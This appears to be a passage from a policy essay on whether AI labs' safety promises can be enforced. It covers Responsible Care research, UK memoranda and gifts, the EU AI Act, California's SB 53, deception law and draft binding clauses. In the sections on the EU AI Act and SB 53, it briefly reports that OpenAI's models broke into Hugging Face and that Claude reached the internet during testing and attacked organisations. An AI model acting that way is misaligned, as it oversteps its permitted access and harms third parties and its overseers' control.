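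Responsible Care's members polluted more than similar firms at the start, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. That gap in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about saying the programme made things worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. But the study found no sign that the programme helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, so without non-members for comparison, Responsible Care could easily have received the credit.

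This can happen even when managers are honest. A company that signs up gets a better reputation immediately, but it pays for cleaner equipment later and alone. If outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, a sincere manager will find it hard to justify the expense to colleagues. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the problems that result. Poor performers join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members do less than they agreed to because nobody is checking (moral hazard), and companies benefit from a reputation that others earned (free riding).

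Later research is mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tries to correct for firms choosing whether to join. It found that members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 69%, or about three a year per 100 plants. Another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

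The difference probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, labs should be better at keeping promises that also protect themselves, such as guarding model weights against theft, than promises that mainly benefit outsiders.

Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents, possibly because the programme was already preventing many of them. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't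 replace enforcement that deters.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, which also inspects itself. The nuclear industry's institute has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it.

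The comparison with AI is imperfect. There are only a few frontier labs, which should make them easier to watch than 1,500 chemical firms, but they compete much harder than nuclear plants did. And King and Lenox could do their study only because a law had forced factories to publish their emissions, while nobody has comparable figures for the labs.

### The British government's agreements and gifts

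In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are statements of intent, so neither side could ordinarily sue the other for ignoring one. The conditions OpenAI accepted from two American attorneys general that year were stronger, because either official could have gone to court.

The announced aims of the Anthropic agreement would be hard to breach even if they were binding. According to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025), Anthropic would share insights into how the public sector can use AI, and its chief executive looked forward to "exploring" how its model Claude could help government agencies.

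A memorandum of this kind also doesn't give a company a right to public data. If a department wanted to send Anthropic records about identifiable people, it would still need a lawful basis under data protection law, and a binding contract if the company acted as its processor. How well public data is protected will therefore depend mainly on the contracts that follow the memorandum.

The government has competing interests in these companies. Its press release on the Anthropic deal, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025), also announced a new name and a stronger security role for the AI Security Institute, the public body that tests frontier models. Anthropic was therefore both a partner in economic growth and a developer whose models the institute would test.

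*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, October 2026) announced a non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its models.

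Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are giving credits rather than cash. Each company sets the price of its own credits, which the laboratory can spend only on that company's services. If the scientists build their tools around one model, they will have to pay for it or rebuild the tools when the credits run out. DeepMind's reviewers had the same worry about hospitals that came to depend on Streams before they knew what it would cost.

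In this laboratory's case, the government can probably still press the companies whose gifts it relies on. The laboratory won't regulate AI companies, it has two competing suppliers, and losing one of them would not interrupt patient care. There is no public evidence that either company asked for anything in return.

The AI Security Institute is in a more delicate position because it has depended on the labs' cooperation to test models before release, even though it will get £120 million of public money from the same spending package. An official who thinks a harsh report might lose the institute access to the next model has a reason to soften it, even if nobody has made a threat. A legal right of access would remove this problem, which Treasury funding doesn't solve.

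The government could also accept each gift under a fixed-term contract that bars the giver from withdrawing it because of a regulator's decision. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't mention any such terms.

### Europe's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its annual revenue.

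The act imposes these duties regardless of what a lab has promised. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice in which they agree to write and follow a safety framework, and a lab can use the code to show that it complies with the act. A lab that ignores its own framework loses this convenient way of showing compliance.

The first serious test of these powers came after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,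 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the scope of this exemption in October. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

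The Commission's argument seems reasonable, because a test that ends with a break-in at another company is not purely internal. But a court might read the exemption more broadly, and the act would then be weakest before release, when OpenAI and Anthropic had their worst incidents of the year.

### When a lab breaks its own framework in California or New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, comes closer to enforcing a lab's own promises. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

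A lab whose framework requires a test for biological weapons knowledge before each release would break California law twice if it skipped the test for one model and then told the public that it had followed the framework. Departing from the framework is one violation, and the false statement is another. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a customer or neighbour who wanted the law enforced would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

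California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to these duties, because they apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The European maximum for a company with $500 million in sales would be at least 15 times as much, and the difference is greater for larger companies because California's limit is a fixed sum.

A lab can also avoid the penalty by changing its framework before it changes its behaviour. SB 53 requires the lab to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. A lab can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic, for example, keeps its compliance framework for California separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

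New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

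California's SB 53 soon turned out to have a large gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. The law defines a reportable incident largely by death, injury or the prospect of a catastrophe, and a break-in at a technology company can be alarming without involving any of these. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

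Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of some safety and liability provisions to industry lobbying. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes late amendments that also reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report a danger. This second change may be more damaging, because an attorney general can't easily discover that a lab skipped an internal test unless an employee reports it.

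*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) gives the best defence of California's SB 53, arguing that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, officials check the claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better laws. Singer and colleagues accept that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Their co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee, now works for the company.

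On this view, modest penalties are tolerable for a few years, but the reporting threshold is a more serious fault. The law was meant to gather evidence, yet it did not require a report of one of the most informative incidents so far. California may soon go further. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal by the attorney general and a state senator for "speed limits" on AI development.

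### When a false promise is itself unlawful

Many countries ban companies from deceiving their customers. This can turn a press release into a legal problem, but only in some circumstances.

The easiest case is a false statement about what a lab does now, such as a claim that outside experts test every model before release when they don't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

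A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can make it honestly and still fail to keep it. The promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. An English judge observed in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is a fact like the state of his digestion, but it is hard to prove. An investigator would need evidence such as an internal email from before the promise in which managers agreed to ignore it.

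Deception law would probably not have helped the Royal Free's patients, because there is no evidence that Suleyman was insincere in 2016 and the patients were not DeepMind's customers. A deception claim over OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power would face a similar difficulty, because failing to deliver the computing power doesn't show what the company's leaders intended when they promised it.

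Regulators have had more success with promises about data that people have already handed over. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had rented out customers' personal information after promising not to. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair, and the settlement required the company to get customers' consent for such changes in future.

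False statements to a regulator are riskier still. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million after finding that this had been technically possible and that Facebook's staff had known it. Facebook's statement, much like DeepMind's, was about linking accounts, but Facebook made it to an authority that could punish it for being wrong.

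Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so shareholders could also sue if a materially false statement about its safety practices misled them and cost them money. However, courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions, and compensation for a fall in the share price does little for anyone harmed by an unsafe model.

Under deception law, a company that no longer plans to keep a promise is also safer deleting it from its website than leaving it up. The law therefore usefully encourages companies to be honest about abandoning their commitments, but it gives them no reason to keep those commitments.

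### The Google promise as a contract

Suleyman promised in 2016 that patient data would "at no stage" be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". A contract could have stated this promise much more precisely. The illustrative draft below, written under English law, has the hospital, DeepMind and Alphabet as parties and names an independent patients' charity as a beneficiary.

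1. **Definitions.** "Patient Data" means every record the hospital supplies, every copy, and anything made from the records that could identify a patient. "Google" means Alphabet and every company it controls except DeepMind. "Link" means to match or combine Patient Data with other information about the same person. "Google Service" means anything Google offers to customers, including cloud storage.
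2. **Limit on use.** DeepMind must not Link Patient Data with information held by Google, put it in a Google Service, or let Google's staff see it.
3. **Change of control.** DeepMind must give the hospital and the charity six months' notice before the app, the team that runs it or this contract moves to another company or comes under another company's management. The move needs the written consent of both. If either refuses, DeepMind must keep the service running unchanged for a year while the hospital finds a replacement.
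4. **Audit.** The hospital and the charity choose an auditor, and DeepMind pays. The auditor may inspect systems and access logs every year and before any move under clause 3, and must publish the findings.
5. **Deletion.** When the contract ends, DeepMind must return the Patient Data to the hospital and delete every copy, including backups, within 60 days. The auditor checks this and publishes the result.
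6. **Enforcement.** Alphabet guarantees all these duties. The charity may enforce them in its own name, and nobody may change or end clauses 1 to 6 without its written consent.

The charity's role relies on the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which lets a contract give enforceable rights to someone who isn't a party to it. Unlike patients under an ordinary hospital contract, the charity could block changes to the terms.

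Clause 3 would have made the biggest difference in November 2018. The trusts' veto covered only their contracts, so DeepMind didn't need their consent to move the team. Under the draft, the move itself would have required consent, and DeepMind would have had to give notice by the spring of 2018, while the review panel still existed.

The definition of "Google Service" would also have spared the public a debate over whether "associated with" covered a Google app or Google's cloud, because moving the records to the cloud would plainly have required the charity's agreement. But the ban on linking records might have changed nothing, since there is no evidence that anyone linked them.

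The charity's consent matters because every hospital using Streams agreed to the transfer. A charity would not have spent three years promoting the partnership, so it would not have been worried about defending it. It might still have agreed, perhaps in return for publication of the new contracts. The auditor would have outlasted the panel. That would have been useful in 2018 and more useful after Streams closed, when patients would have had a public answer about their records under the deletion clause.

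The draft has drawbacks. The Royal Free said it wanted Google's cloud to make the app more resilient, and a stubborn charity could have blocked a change that was good for patients. Alphabet might also have refused to sign. But the hospital's bargaining position was strongest in 2015, when DeepMind badly wanted an NHS partner and had never provided a healthcare service. A single trust may not realise how much it can ask for, so NHS England could write standard terms for all trusts.

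### A promise to halt training

Anthropic's original promise was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. A binding version might read:

> If the Evaluator finds that a model has reached a capability listed in Schedule 1, and has not certified the safeguards listed in Schedule 2, the Company must stop all training of that model and of any more capable model within 48 hours. It may resume only when the Evaluator certifies the safeguards in writing. If the Evaluator cannot tell whether the model has reached the capability, the Company must act as if it has.

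The contract would define training to include every stage, as well as work by subsidiaries and contractors. The Evaluator could inspect computing records at the data centres. Anyone buying the company or the model would first have to accept the same terms. Instead of deleting the existing weights, the company would have to keep them secure during the pause. A government agency would be the other party and could ask a court to order the company to stop.

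The sentence about uncertainty addresses one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise, which was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It would also cause false alarms, each of which could cost the company a lot of money. The schedules would need regular updates because tests go out of date quickly. The Evaluator would have to approve these updates, because the promise would be no firmer than before if the company could make them alone.

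The hardest problem is finding someone who would reliably enforce the clause. The Royal Free's patients had an interest in their records even if Google's competitors behaved worse. But a government might want a lab to continue training because a rival country is catching up, or because its army uses the models. Giving a second, independent body the right to sue would help, but a government determined to continue the training could change the law.

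Labs could instead promise each other to pause. This might break competition law, since rivals who agree to limit what they produce may be acting as a cartel. King and Lenox mention the same problem in the chemical industry, where competition rules limited the penalties members could impose on each other. Each lab signing a separate contract with a government would reduce the risk.

### Would companies stop making promises?

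A serious objection to all of these legal tools is that if breaking a promise leads to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. A careful lab with a detailed framework could pay a penalty for missing one of its own tests, while a careless lab that promised almost nothing would face no penalty. The public might end up with vaguer frameworks and less information.

SB 53 creates some of this incentive, because a lab chooses much of the content of the framework it must obey. The chemical companies' code on "ongoing reduction" shows how little a commitment can require when those bound by it write it. OpenAI already calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", a phrase that would be hard to enforce in court.

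A law can set minimum duties for labs, whatever they promise. SB 53 does this to some extent by requiring large developers to publish a framework that covers certain subjects. A stricter law could also specify which dangers a lab must test for and who checks the results. Careless labs would then have duties too, so careful labs would be at less of a disadvantage for promising more.

Regulators can also treat honest mistakes leniently. A lab that misses a test, reports it within days and repairs the damage should face a much smaller penalty than one that hides it. A law could also let companies change a promise only after public notice, perhaps 90 days, so that they couldn't drop it as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic could still have revised its framework in February 2026 under such a law, but only after the notice period.

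A company's willingness to bind itself also depends on who wants the promise. A hospital, government department or other large customer can refuse to buy until the company signs, so companies will accept some binding terms to get the business. Palantir accepted strict limits on NHS data in return for a contract worth up to £330 million. Companies have much less reason to make binding promises to the general public, who have nothing to withhold. A promise to stop training is mostly a promise to the public, and few labs are likely to make it binding unless a law requires their competitors to do the same.

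Even if companies promised less, the loss might be smaller than it appears. The Royal Free's patients might have been better off in 2016 with no assurance about Google than with an unenforceable one, because journalists and regulators would have had more reason to ask what was in the contract.
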